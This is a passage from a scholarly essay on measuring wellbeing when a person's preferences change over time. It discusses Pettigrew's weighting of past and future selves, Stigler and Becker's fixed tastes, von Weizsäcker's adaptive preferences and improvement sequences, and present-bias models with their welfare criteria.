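The second compromise is closer than the first to all three friends, so nobody has a reason to prefer the first. To generalise this, Pettigrew needs a measure of distance, and he proposes five conditions it should meet. One is that two people do not move further apart when they both come to value some new thing equally. Only ordinary straight-line distance, or a rescaling of it, meets all five. If we plot the friends as points on a graph, their weighted averages fill the triangle between them. Any compromise outside the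 triangle can be replaced by one that is closer to all three friends, but any change to a compromise inside it moves it further from at least one of them.

This is a good argument against compromises outside the triangle, but it does not rule out giving all the weight to one member, because the corners of the triangle are weighted averages too. It also concerns one group judging the same things, whereas your two futures, as a parent and without children, contain different selves. A weighted average for an outcome can be any number between the lowest and highest values that its selves give it. So the argument requires only that the childless life be worth between 8 and 10, and life as a parent between 4 and 12, which is not enough to decide between them.

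### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality forbids almost no weights. He instead offers considerations for setting them, most of which develop Parfit's view that we have reason to care more about the selves with whom we are more closely connected. The few requirements he accepts are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones.

Pettigrew rejects Brandt's view that the values of past selves count for nothing. He gives the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up time she would have spent painting and walking in the country to teach her, and hoped that she would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going, but it would be reasonable for her to go because her grandmother wanted her to. Pettigrew thinks the same is true within one life. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has just fallen in love with physics. As a schoolgirl she stayed at home to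 study and practise while her friends went out, and without that work she would not have a place to study physics. Pettigrew argues that people who have justly benefited from their past selves' sacrifices owe it to those selves to give their preferences some weight.

He defines sacrifice narrowly. An action does not count if the person expected something in return, or would have got it if their plan had succeeded. Teaching Roshni was a sacrifice if her grandmother did it so that Roshni *could* go to university, but not if she did it so that Roshni *would* go. This definition has an awkward consequence for Bricker's dying author, whose case seemed to be the best one for counting past desires. The author gave his life to a book because he wanted it to make him famous, so he probably made no sacrifice by this definition. He therefore now owes his old ambition nothing on this ground, though he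 may still give it weight.

Pettigrew defends giving less weight to future selves who are further away, because you will share fewer memories, beliefs and hopes with them. The risk of dying first is not enough to justify this. Suppose you prefer one block of chocolate today to two in a week's time, and each block is worth the same to you. That risk would explain your choice only if you thought you had at least a 50% chance of dying this week.

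The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that discounting by connection will make your preferences reverse over time, so that someone could exploit you. For instance, you might pay in the morning to swap a ticket for one musical for a ticket to another, then pay again in the afternoon to swap back. Pettigrew's theory has the same consequence if you always give most weight to your present self. Pettigrew accepts this but denies that it makes you irrational. Acting on your morning preference all day would have saved you money, but your afternoon self would have thought the outcome worse, and he sees no neutral standpoint from which to say which self is right.

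Always giving every self the same weight would avoid the reversals, but Pettigrew thinks it would alienate people from their own decisions and reward them too much for adapting. Suppose Aneri's past, present and future selves would all value a life in conservation at 6. Her past and present selves value a life in the police at 2, but as a police officer she would come to value it at 18. With equal weights, the police life is worth (2 + 2 + 18) ÷ 3, or about 7.3, which is more than 6, so she should join the police. By the same reasoning, people in an oppressive society should sometimes learn to like it, even when they could make it less oppressive instead.

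He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are far from your present ones. Aneri should then join the police only if her future self has a weight above 0.25. The same idea protects Fernando, who wants to bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity but knows he will regret it when he retires. His retired self can't win just by objecting more strongly, because stronger objections move its values further from his present ones and so lower its weight. This is a sensible way to protect people's commitments, but it counts against any choice that would change someone deeply, even for the better.

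### Whether any weights are correct

In the parenthood example, the choice depends on whether the present self's weight is above or below 0.4. Under this theory, two people with the same values and the same forecast should choose differently if one gives the present self a weight of 0.35 and the other 0.45, and neither need be mistaken. Someone who can't decide whether to have a child probably can't tell whether their weight is above 0.4.

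The averaging formula doesn't specify whether equal weights, which sound like a natural default, should apply to sets of values or to years. If each set of values counts as one self, your present self has a weight of 0.5 and you should stay childless. Suppose instead that each year of adult life counts equally, and that you are forty, have had your present values since you were twenty, and will live to eighty. Your present values then have a weight of one third, and you should have the child. If you were deciding at forty-five, their weight would be about 0.42 and you should not. That makes some sense, since an older parent has fewer years left to enjoy parenthood.

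Burri (2022) raises a similar objection in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*. In the published version of Fernando's case, when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Closeness of values favours the charity. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows that she will prefer the charity later. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give her later self more weight because its values are morally better.

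As Burri points out, the theory can easily allow this. It gives so little guidance because we can add any consideration we find persuasive and adjust the weights to suit. Burri still recommends the book to people facing hard choices, arguing that no work in decision theory can do much better.

Pettigrew largely accepts that the weights are open, much as decision theorists usually don't tell people how much to value things, though he thinks philosophers can usefully suggest what to consider when setting them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a blog post summarising the book, he adds that we have something like a moral duty to give our future selves some weight, but that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". This position is reasonable if the question is what a person may rationally choose, but less satisfactory if we want to know which life would be better for them.

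Weights that favour whichever self is present cause a further problem for a measure of wellbeing. Suppose you always give your present self a weight of 0.7. Before you decide, life as a parent is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4. If you have the child anyway, the parent becomes the present self, and the same life is worth 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6. In reply to a related worry, Pettigrew says that someone choosing for a group need not consider what weights the other members would use. That may be right for choices, but a measure of how well a life goes should not rise just because time has passed. Fixed weights would avoid this, but they would bring back the problems that led him to reject equal weights.

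### His test for nudges

Pettigrew uses the theory to replace the "as judged by themselves" test for nudges. On his version, a nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted averages favour it both before and after it happens. This gives the right answer for the would-be parent whose value for parenthood would fall from 128 to 12 if he adopted. If his present self has a weight of three quarters, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. He values a childless life at 120, so the government should not nudge him into adopting.

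The result is more surprising for the happily child-free man, whose case was meant to show the flaw in the original test. Pettigrew supposes that the man values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but that as a parent he would value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, so the nudge is legitimate. Any future value above 24 would have been enough. Pettigrew can say that the man's own weights justify the nudge, but anyone who thought it wrong for officials to push the man towards a goal he did not have will probably still think so.

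The test also requires officials to know what weights people use. Pettigrew suggests they could learn this from what people say and what they have chosen before. If someone has never set weights, officials need strong evidence of how that person would set them, because otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' aims. He thinks that when officials and citizens disagree about what is rational, for example about how much to discount one's old age, officials should nearly always follow the citizen's view. Pettigrew admits that the knowledge his test requires is "hard to come by".

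### Which self should be autonomous

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, raises several problems for the idea that people should shape their own lives, and leaves them unsolved. Many philosophers think you are autonomous if you would endorse your preferences on reflection, but they then have to say when you must endorse them. If endorsing them while you have them is enough, an addict may count as autonomous. If you must have endorsed them beforehand, many devoted parents do not count, because they would once have rejected the preferences they now have.

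Another problem is whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each self. Suppose you want to spend five minutes on social media but know that once you log on you will want to spend thirty. You could install an app that logs you off after five. You may be exercising your autonomy by installing it if autonomy belongs to the whole person, but if it belongs to each self, you are taking away an option your later self would have chosen. By averaging the two selves' values, you might learn whether installing the app is the better choice, but not whether your earlier self has the right to choose for the later one.

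## Economists on tastes that consumption itself changes

To average the values of different selves, Pettigrew has to measure how strongly each self values an outcome. Economists usually try to look only at how people rank their options. On this approach, a policy benefits you if you prefer its results. But people get used to new circumstances, so a policy that changes what they have may also change what they prefer. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares judging a policy by preferences it changes to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks economists have clung to the assumption of fixed tastes because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what its own members want.

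### Fixed tastes and accumulated habits

Stigler and Becker (1977) give the best-known defence of that assumption in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. If someone's behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in the person's income or in the prices they face, including costs that have no posted price. They admit that nobody can prove this directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

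One of Stigler and Becker's examples is music. Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they are likely to want. Stigler and Becker reply that what people want is appreciation, which they produce by combining listening time with skill. Listening builds this skill, which the two economists call consumption capital. Suppose an hour of opera gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three, and each values an hour of their time at $30. A unit then costs the beginner $30 and the experienced listener $10. The experienced listener consumes more appreciation because it is cheaper, even though both have the same underlying taste for it.

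Heroin works the other way, because the user wants euphoria and each dose reduces how much of it later doses will give. As euphoria gets more expensive, the user consumes less of it but may still use more heroin. If a unit of euphoria comes to require twice as much heroin and the user cuts back on euphoria by only a quarter, heroin use rises by half.

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) developed this idea into a theory in which an addict follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. A blog post, *Becker, Grossman, and Murphy (1991) on Rational Addiction* (2015), gives the utility function from a later version as u(c, S, y), where c is current consumption of the addictive good, S is the stock of addictive capital and y is everything else. S changes over time, while the function u stays fixed. If past consumption affects present consumption strongly enough,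 a small deviation from certain levels of use can grow into heavy addiction or lead to abstention. The theory also implies that people end strong addictions by stopping abruptly.

Stigler and Becker conclude that someone who takes heroin and accurately foresees the consequences is better off than if somebody had stopped them. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* points out that the rational addiction model implies that governments should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm users do to others.

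The same paper finds the earlier evidence for the model very fragile and proposes a better test. In that test, smokers cut down in the months after a state passed a cigarette tax increase but before it took effect. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but it doesn't show that their tastes are fixed, since someone who expects cigarettes to change their tastes also has a reason to smoke less now. It also doesn't show that they smoke the right amount by their own standards, because people can look ahead and still give the present too much weight.

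An economist can redescribe almost any change of taste as a change in some kind of capital. This helps measure wellbeing only if the person has one stable ranking of the combinations of consumption and capital. They may well have one for music, since somebody who knows nothing about opera can agree that it is better to hear it with a trained ear than an untrained one. Harsanyi dealt with caviar in the same way. But Nagel's young and old selves can disagree even when both know how each life feels to somebody who enjoys it, so no single function represents both their rankings. An economist who uses a single function anyway has decided how much one self's satisfaction counts against the other's, which is the comparison economists wanted to avoid.

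### Attempts to do without fixed tastes

Other economists accepted that tastes change. In the 1950s, Harsanyi wrote about the welfare economics of variable tastes, but his later theory avoids the conflict by counting only present preferences. In 1993, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis asked why an economy should satisfy the wants people happen to have, when different starting conditions would have given them others.

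Amartya Sen, and Becker in his later work, appealed to preferences about preferences. Von Weizsäcker objects that if these higher-order preferences are fixed, the approach brings back the old assumption of fixed preferences at a higher level.

In his work on habits in the 1970s, Robert Pollak examined where people's spending settles once their tastes have adjusted to it. Sometimes a single utility function would generate this long-run pattern. Pollak denied that such a function measures welfare, since it may describe only the spending that habits produce. Von Weizsäcker's theory is an attempt to interpret such a function in terms of welfare.

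### Improvement by small steps

Von Weizsäcker published the first version of his theory in 1971, for a world with only two goods. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he recalls that nobody followed up the results because many theorists thought they could not hold for more than two goods. That paper extends them to any number of goods, and his open-access book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024) sets out the theory at length.

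He assumes that if you keep consuming the same basket of goods, your tastes eventually settle. Your preferences are *adaptive* if, whenever you prefer a new basket while used to your old one, you still prefer the new one after getting used to it. For example, someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after getting used to living there. Preferences that never change also meet the definition. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the term differently, for wants that people scale down to what seems attainable.

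A person with adaptive preferences may still prefer Berlin while living in Berlin and Paris while living in Paris, so neither set of tastes favours moving. Rather than have economists advise everyone to stay where they are, von Weizsäcker asks whether a series of smaller changes could lead from one position to the other, with the person's tastes changing along the way. In an *improvement sequence*, the person prefers each basket of goods to the previous one, judging by the tastes they formed while consuming the previous one.

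A special case of one of his two-good models shows how this can work. Suppose someone chooses between three weekly baskets of hot drinks:

| Basket | Cups of coffee | Cups of tea | Coffee × tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| **B** | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| **C** | 4 | 9 | 36 |

Suppose a person who is used to *a* cups of coffee and *b* cups of tea judges a basket of *c* cups of coffee and *t* cups of tea by the sum *a*/*c* + *b*/*t*. They prefer baskets with lower sums, and the basket they are used to always has a sum of 2.

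Lower scores are better here, and the option a person is used to always scores 2. Someone used to A gives C a score of 8/4 + 2/9, or about 2.22, and prefers to stay with A. Someone used to C gives A a score of 4/8 + 9/2 = 5, and prefers to stay with C. But someone used to A gives B a score of about 1.83, and is glad to switch. Once used to B, they give C a score of about 1.94, and switch again. They have moved from A to C in two steps they approved of, although they would have refused to move there directly.

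They can't return in the same way. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so a/c + b/t can be below 2 only if c × t is greater than a × b. Every approved step therefore raises the number in the last column. That number doesn't depend on what the person is used to, so it ranks the baskets the same way even as the person's tastes change.

### The two theorems

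Von Weizsäcker proves theorems about when this works in general. Theorem 1 is that if preferences are adaptive and some further conditions hold, no improvement sequence returns to its starting point. Very small changes in baskets or tastes must not reverse a preference, and people must prefer having more of everything. He also restricts how the rankings may differ between tastes. If one curve joins all the baskets that someone finds exactly as good as a given basket, and another does the same for that basket under different tastes, the two curves must either coincide or meet only at that basket. With more than two goods, he further assumes that if a person can improve from basket x to basket z by way of basket y, they can also do so by way of some mixture of x and z.

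The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for the case where we can measure happiness. He assumes that people are happiest with any given basket once they are used to it. Each step in an improvement sequence then makes them happier, because they already prefer the new basket and getting used to it can't make it worse for them. They therefore can't end up back where they started. On this assumption, diagonalism also ranks the last basket in the sequence above the first, because the person values the last basket, once used to it, more than they valued the first.

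Theorem 2 goes in the other direction. Suppose that no improvement sequence ever returns to its start, and that at given prices and income a person's spending eventually settles at the same point, whatever tastes they began with. If preferences are also continuous and people want more of everything, then the person's preferences are adaptive and there is a fixed function V that ranks all the baskets. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y.

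The proof uses the person's long-run spending. If they settle on one basket when they could have afforded another, an improvement sequence leads from the other basket to the one they settled on. A circle of such choices would therefore produce a circular improvement sequence, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. So the choices must be consistent enough for a single utility function to generate them. In the drinks example, V is coffee × tea, or any increasing function of it.

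If preferences are adaptive, demand should respond more to a price change over the long run than at first, because people come to like what they have switched to. Economists can test this prediction, and von Weizsäcker cites substantial evidence on habit formation that fits it. But the evidence concerns what people buy, so it can support V as a description of their habits without showing that V measures how well off they are.

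The extra conditions in Theorem 1 are essential, as one of his own examples shows:

| Basket you are used to | Your ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| **A** | B, A, C |
| **B** | C, B, A |
| **C** | A, C, B |

These preferences are adaptive, but they lead from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. In the summary of *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) says that improvement sequences avoid circles "if and only if preferences are adaptive". That claim is too strong without those conditions, and a chapter of his book, *Improvement Sequences*, says that the result needs additional assumptions.

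If you swap the labels B and C, this is Bykvist's example of three possible lives, each worse than another. The two match because, when preferences are adaptive, a person prefers each step of an improvement sequence both before taking it and after getting used to the result, which is the condition in Bykvist's Dominance principle for calling one life better than another. So von Weizsäcker's ranking is built from steps that satisfy Dominance, and Theorem 1 establishes when a chain of them can't form a cycle.

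His theory therefore also faces Bykvist's objection to Dominance. In Bykvist's grid, moving from single to married life is an approved step and moving back is not. The married life therefore ranks higher, although only the single self would favour its own life. The assumption behind the short proof fails here, because the single self values married life at 8, but getting used to it lowers that value to 0. So the theory is most convincing where getting used to something makes people like it more, and less so where both selves prefer a life that the person would not enjoy.

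### The marriage and career cases

In the original marriage case, you would prefer whichever life you were not leading. Marrying is therefore an approved step, and so is divorcing afterwards, which takes you back to where you began. A person with such preferences, which von Weizsäcker calls anti-adaptive, can repeat this cycle indefinitely, and each step is an improvement by their preferences at the time. His theory does not rank the two lives, but diagonalism can still compare how much you would like each one.

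Von Weizsäcker has a good answer to some everyday examples of this kind. If you had meat yesterday, you may want fish today and meat again tomorrow. He suggests looking at longer periods, over which you have a stable preference for a varied diet. This doesn't help with the marriage case, since few people want a life that alternates between marriage and divorce.

He could also reply that such cases are rare. He argues that people's conduct would be far less predictable and institutions far less stable if preferences were not adaptive, and even calls the success of western society "proof" that they are. In his comment on the theory, *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg objects that this argument covers only two possibilities, adaptive and anti-adaptive preferences, when some other theory of behaviour might explain the same stability. Vanberg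 still thinks adaptive preferences capture something important about human psychology. Both points seem right, and a person could easily have adaptive preferences about food and anti-adaptive ones about marriage.

As in the Berlin and Paris case, no approved step leads directly from either career to the other, but there may be an indirect route. The philosopher might be glad to spend a summer playing the fiddle in Sweden, then, having enjoyed it, want to work half-time, and later want to give up the post altogether. If a series of approved steps leads to the fiddler's life and none leads back, the theory ranks the fiddler's life higher.

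Often no such route exists, because careers can't be divided finely enough. A half-time philosopher may be unable to keep the post, and a half-time fiddler may be too out of practice to be hired. Theorem 1 relies on baskets that can vary continuously, and von Weizsäcker says he can't directly extend his result to goods that come only in whole numbers. If every intermediate life is worse by the tastes of the person who would have to enter it, we can't use the theory to determine which career is better.

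A person can get stuck even when the intermediate steps exist. Von Weizsäcker considers a case where a person's spending settles at different points depending on their initial tastes. One point may rank lower than another on V, but every small change the person can afford from there looks worse to them. An improvement sequence to the better point may exist only if they can spend more than their income for a while and repay the money once their tastes have changed. He suspects that countries get stuck in the same way. The British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care. He conjectures that two of the three countries would be better off with a different system, though we can't tell which two from the strength of their preferences.

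### Whether a path of approved steps leads somewhere better

The person in the drinks example initially prefers basket A to basket C, but V ranks C above A. To treat V as a measure of welfare, we need a reason to overrule that initial preference.

Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would rather follow an improvement sequence than keep the basket it starts from, even though they know their tastes will change. He calls this the Improvement Axiom and regards it as a weak assumption about ordinary behaviour.

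Christoph Vanberg finds it plausible that a series of steps, each preferred when it is taken, leaves someone better off when they are learning to enjoy the piano, but much less plausible for alcohol and tobacco. Suppose someone who drinks one glass of wine every evening would slightly prefer two. Once used to two, they prefer three, and so on up to a bottle. They approve each step by the tastes they have when they take it, and they like the bottle once used to it. But if they could see at the start where this was leading, they might well refuse the second glass, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational. Von Weizsäcker says people generally don't know in detail how their preferences will change. That may explain why they accept improvements one at a time, but it makes their acceptance weaker evidence that they would choose the end result.

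Vanberg's more basic objection is that the axiom concerns whole sequences, while V ranks single baskets. Someone can prefer a sequence that keeps improving to one that stays the same without thinking that its last basket is better than its first. To infer that the last basket is better, von Weizsäcker needs a further principle, which he does not state, that a preferred sequence ends with a better basket than it began with.

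The intermediate steps matter as well as the person's satisfaction at the end. Someone who was forced from A to C might also come to like C, but someone who went by way of B agreed to each change before making it. That agreement is a good reason to think that nobody wronged them, but a weaker reason to think that they benefited, because each change also altered the standard they used to judge the next one. Someone could take Bricker's complacency pill in small daily doses, each day preferring to take one more, and so approve every step towards a contentment they had found abhorrent at the start.

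Vanberg also worries about coercion. If V shows what is truly better for people, the coffee drinker who refuses to switch to basket C is mistaken about their own good. An economist advising the government could then recommend forcing the change on them, much as a parent might force a child to learn the piano. Von Weizsäcker would presumably not want this, since he says that in a free society a person's choice is legitimate simply because it is theirs.

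Christoph Vanberg therefore turns to a distinction drawn by another economist, Viktor Vanberg. *Utility individualism* judges policies by how well they serve people's true interests, while *choice individualism* holds that people should be allowed to choose for themselves. A choice individualist doesn't need a single correct ranking of the options, so it doesn't matter whether preferences are adaptive. Choice individualism is probably the better basis for limiting what governments may do. But like the best version of the present-aim view, it is a theory of who should decide, so we can't use it to judge whether the coffee drinker would be better off with more tea.

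Choice individualism has its own difficulty with changing tastes. Viktor Vanberg requires choices to be voluntary and informed, and thinks economists can help mainly by giving people better information, but information may not be enough. In an experiment Halpern and colleagues published in 2013, seriously ill patients chose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. When the form already had comfort care ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 43% when life extension was ticked. The researchers then explained what they had done and let the patients choose again, but only two of 132 changed their minds. Perhaps some patients had no settled preference before they saw the form.

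Von Weizsäcker suggests that advertising may be illegitimate if it keeps people at a point that ranks lower on V than one they would otherwise have reached, and gives cigarette advertising as a possible example. Applying this test requires knowing V, which is hardest to establish when people are stuck, because their behaviour shows only the point where they have settled. In another article from 2014, he argues that people's preferences are a legitimate guide to their welfare as long as several influences compete to shape them. Competition gives people alternatives to what they are used to, but it does not ensure that they can use them, since someone facing too many options may take the default and then get used to that.

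## Multiple-selves models and welfare criteria that every self accepts

Von Weizsäcker's coffee drinker comes to like tea by drinking it, and the change lasts. Other changes of preference recur daily. Someone who plans on Monday to do their accounts on Tuesday may wake up on Tuesday preferring Wednesday, and on Wednesday wish they had kept to the plan. Economists model such a person as a series of selves, one for each day. The selves agree about how pleasant or unpleasant things are, but disagree about when they should happen. A measure of wellbeing that relies only on what all of a person's selves accept should work here if it works anywhere, because these selves disagree about so little.

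### A bias towards the present

Robert Strotz began this work in 1956 by showing that people will want to restrict their own future choices unless they discount the future at a constant rate, as Laibson recounts in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, even though this meant giving up interest. In 1968 Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed a simple form of discounting with a rate that isn't constant, to describe how much one generation cares about later ones. Laibson then applied it to the selves of one person.

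On this model, the value that a person places at time t on everything from then on is:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

Here u measures how good or bad each day is. The factor δ is the ordinary discount, which reduces the value of each further day by the same proportion. If β is 1, the person's ranking of two future dates never changes as the dates get closer. If β is below 1, the person has a present bias, because β reduces the value of every day after today by the same extra proportion. When the earlier date arrives, it loses this extra discount, and the ranking may reverse.

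Discounting at a constant rate can't explain noticeable impatience from one day to the next. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine someone who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. At a constant rate, this person would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year, and nobody is that impatient.

Suppose β is 0.7, there is no other discounting, and a task costs 10 units of unpleasantness today or 12 tomorrow. The selves see the two options like this:

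| | Cost of doing it today | Cost of doing it tomorrow | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yesterday's self** | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | Today |
| **Today's self** | 10 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | Tomorrow |
| **Tomorrow's self** | 0 | 12 | Today |

The zero reflects the usual assumption that people do not mind unpleasantness once it is past. Bernheim (2008) points out in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that choices can't confirm this, because nobody can choose their own past. The assumption hardly matters in this example, because tomorrow's self would prefer the delay only if they weighted past unpleasantness more than 1.2 times as heavily as present unpleasantness.

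### What all the selves can agree on

The most cautious way to compare the options is the intrapersonal Pareto criterion, which Steven Goldman and Laibson used in work on saving. Under this criterion, one option is better for a person than another if no self ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. It gives no ranking in the example, because today's self prefers to wait and the other two do not.

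The criterion is attractive because it avoids weighing today's reluctance against tomorrow's regret, or calling any self mistaken. But O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, think it requires too much agreement, since a single self can block a ranking that virtually all the others accept. If today's self would rather delay a task, the criterion can't rank doing it today above delaying it, however many earlier selves wanted it done today.

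The criterion is more useful when people put something off repeatedly. Suppose the deadline is the day after tomorrow, when the burden of the task will be 14.4. Today's self waits, expecting to do the task tomorrow. But tomorrow's self will compare a burden of 12 with one of 0.7 × 14.4 = 10.08, and will wait too. The person therefore does the task on the last day. Every self considers this worse than doing it today, though for today's self the difference is slight, at 10.08 against 10.

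Someone who foresaw the second delay would do the task today. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a one-off task has an immediate cost and a later reward, people who foresee their own bias never end up with a result that all their selves could improve on, while people who do not foresee it may. When the reward comes first, people who do not foresee their bias never end up with such a result, but people who foresee it may, because someone who expects to give in later sees less point in holding out now.

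Selves can also agree on a general rule when they would not agree on a single act. Suppose a treat gives 10 units of pleasure on the day and takes away 12 the next day, and each self gives later days 0.7 of the weight it gives its own. Today's self gains 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 from its own treat, but loses 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4 from each treat that a later self will have. If there are only two days for treats, today's self would rather have both treats than neither. If there are three, it loses 2.8 from the later treats, which is more than it gains from its own, so it would prefer a rule against all of them. The later selves would prefer the rule too, since without it they would bear the losses from earlier treats.

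Behavioural economists often judge a plan by the preferences of the first self, and critics such as Ariel Rubinstein have asked why that self should be special. In *Commitment and Welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2014) show that the first self's judgment is consistent with the Pareto criterion once the person has enough selves who make decisions, and sometimes three are enough. This supports using the first self's preferences to judge decades of saving, but it doesn't help with a single task that one self wants to put off.

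Even when every self accepts a rule, each would do best by being the only one to break it. This is one reason to value savings that are hard to spend. If people can borrow instantly against their savings, the current self can spend more, but so can every later self. Laibson calculates that if β is 0.6, a typical consumer would need a one-off payment worth 9% of a year's output to accept such an economy.

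Agreement between selves is not always a good guide to wellbeing. Bykvist argued against Dominance that two selves can both prefer a life that the person would not favour while living it. This is less of a worry here because the selves agree on how good or bad each day is. An objective proposed for AI systems, discussed in a later section, also relies on unanimity.

### Judging from a distance

O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer to judge by a person's long-run utility. They imagine a self who exists before any of the choices, has nothing to decide, and gives all later days equal weight. This is equivalent to setting β to 1, which removes the bias. The costs are then 10 and 12, so the person should do the task today.

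Their reason is that present bias is usually a self-control problem, in which people pursue immediate gratification day after day. One can strengthen this argument by noting that today's self already accepts the long-run weights for other days. If a similar choice were coming up next week, today's self would want the person not to delay. The long-run criterion only applies the same standard to today.

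This approach treats today's self as mistaken, but the person's choices do not show that. Bernheim lists several explanations that fit exactly the same choices. The person may care equally about every day but give immediate costs too much weight, which is roughly how George Akerlof explained procrastination in 1991. Or the person may really care only 0.7 times as much about each day as about the day before, but worry too much about the distant future because of an irrational anxiety. In that case, yesterday's self should have put the cost of doing the task today at 7 and tomorrow at 0.7 × 0.7 × 12 = 5.88, and was therefore mistaken to want it done today.

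In a third explanation, a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer bargain over every choice, and β measures the planner's bargaining power. Bernheim doubts that brain scans could distinguish between these explanations. Scans might show which regions are active when someone considers an immediate reward, but not whether that activity represents a preference or a temptation.

The explanation based on anxiety is hard to believe, even though choices can't rule it out. Someone who really valued each day at 70% of the day before would care only 8% as much about a day one week away as about today, and hardly at all about a day next month. Few people would endorse that attitude to their own lives on reflection. So the long-run criterion probably gives the right answer for everyday procrastination.

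It is less convincing for pleasures. Bernheim observes that one could just as well argue that people properly appreciate a reward only when they have it, and think about it too abstractly when they plan ahead. A guest who stays at a party longer than they intended may have misjudged beforehand how good it would be, but that would not be a mistake about how to weigh one day against another.

The choice of criterion can affect what a government should do. Stigler and Becker thought that a drug user who foresees the consequences gains nothing from being stopped. But according to Rasmusen (2012), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001 that cigarette taxes can make smokers with a present bias better off, judged by the utility of the first self. They recognised that the Pareto criterion could also justify intervention. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the long-run and Pareto criteria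 often lead to the same conclusions.

The long-run criterion can't settle Nagel's case because the young adventurer and his older self have no common scale of good and bad days. People who procrastinate do have a single scale, so their selves still share a standard once we remove the bias.

### Relying only on choices that do not conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This criterion doesn't require saying which self is mistaken. They prove that, under weak assumptions, its rankings never form a cycle. They also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what the person chooses.

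In the example, yesterday's self would have committed to doing the task today if they could, while today's self chooses to wait. Since these choices conflict, the criterion ranks neither option above the other. Tomorrow's regret doesn't count, because tomorrow's self has no choice left to make. An economist could get a ranking by ignoring either yesterday's choice or today's, but Bernheim thinks neither is obviously the better guide.

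Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of a choice as part of its circumstances, just as they treat the way a form presents the options. Their criterion therefore doesn't rank the health plans for Sunstein's Mary either, since she takes whichever plan is the default. If a person could face any set of options in any circumstance, and chose consistently within each circumstance, the criterion would agree with a Pareto criterion that treats each circumstance as a separate "self". Bernheim says this justifies the Pareto criterion in such cases without assuming that the brain contains several decision-makers.

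Present bias does not fit these conditions, and the Bernheim–Rangel criterion can have surprising results when people have it. Suppose β is still 0.7, and someone can have either 10 units of enjoyment on each of three days or 9.5 on each. Taking the first option, which looks clearly better, would let tomorrow's self swap the last two days' enjoyment for 17.1 units tomorrow and nothing the day after. Tomorrow's self would accept, because 17.1 is more than 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17.

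Today's self foresees the swap and values the result at 10 + 0.7 × 17.1, or about 22. They value having 9.5 units every day at 9.5 + 0.7 × 19, or 22.8, so they choose that instead. Because the person has chosen 9.5 a day when 10 a day was available, the criterion can no longer rank 10 a day as better.

Bernheim accepts this kind of result and replies that anyone who rejects it is implicitly judging that such a choice should not count, and should say so and exclude it. That is fair, but it makes the rankings depend on which choices an economist excludes. Bernheim's main proposal is to exclude choices in which people are mistaken about the facts. That would exclude the choice of the useless drug by Harsanyi's man with pneumonia, but not the choice to put off the task, since today's self knows exactly what each option involves.

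Without further exclusions, the criterion also provides little guidance on long-term choices. Bernheim notes that if the periods are as short as a day, it may be useful only for problems such as short-term procrastination, not retirement saving, even when β is 0.95.

Bernheim defines welfare by what people would choose, and does not claim to measure wellbeing. He argues that respecting people's choices may generally make their lives go better, or that people may have a right to decide for themselves. He doubts that economists can measure wellbeing directly, partly because people can only say how satisfied they are from the perspective of their present age, which raises Nagel's problem again.

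His criterion does not settle the question either. That is acceptable if a government wants to know when it may overrule someone's choices, but a person who wants to know whether their youth or their old age went better will usually get no answer.

### How strong the bias is

In the example, today's self puts off the task only if 12β is less than 10, which means β is below about 0.83. With a weaker bias (a higher β), all three selves agree and the three criteria give the same result.

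Experiments that offer people money now or more money later are a poor way to measure β. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain that present bias is about when people enjoy or suffer something, and people need not spend money on the day they receive it. Recent experiments have therefore asked people to do tedious work instead.

One such experiment, published in 2026, measured present bias separately for effort and for money. Over three days, participants recruited online typed strings of characters. They chose how much of this work to do at various rates of pay, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later one. All payments came on the third day, so only choices made that day brought money immediately.

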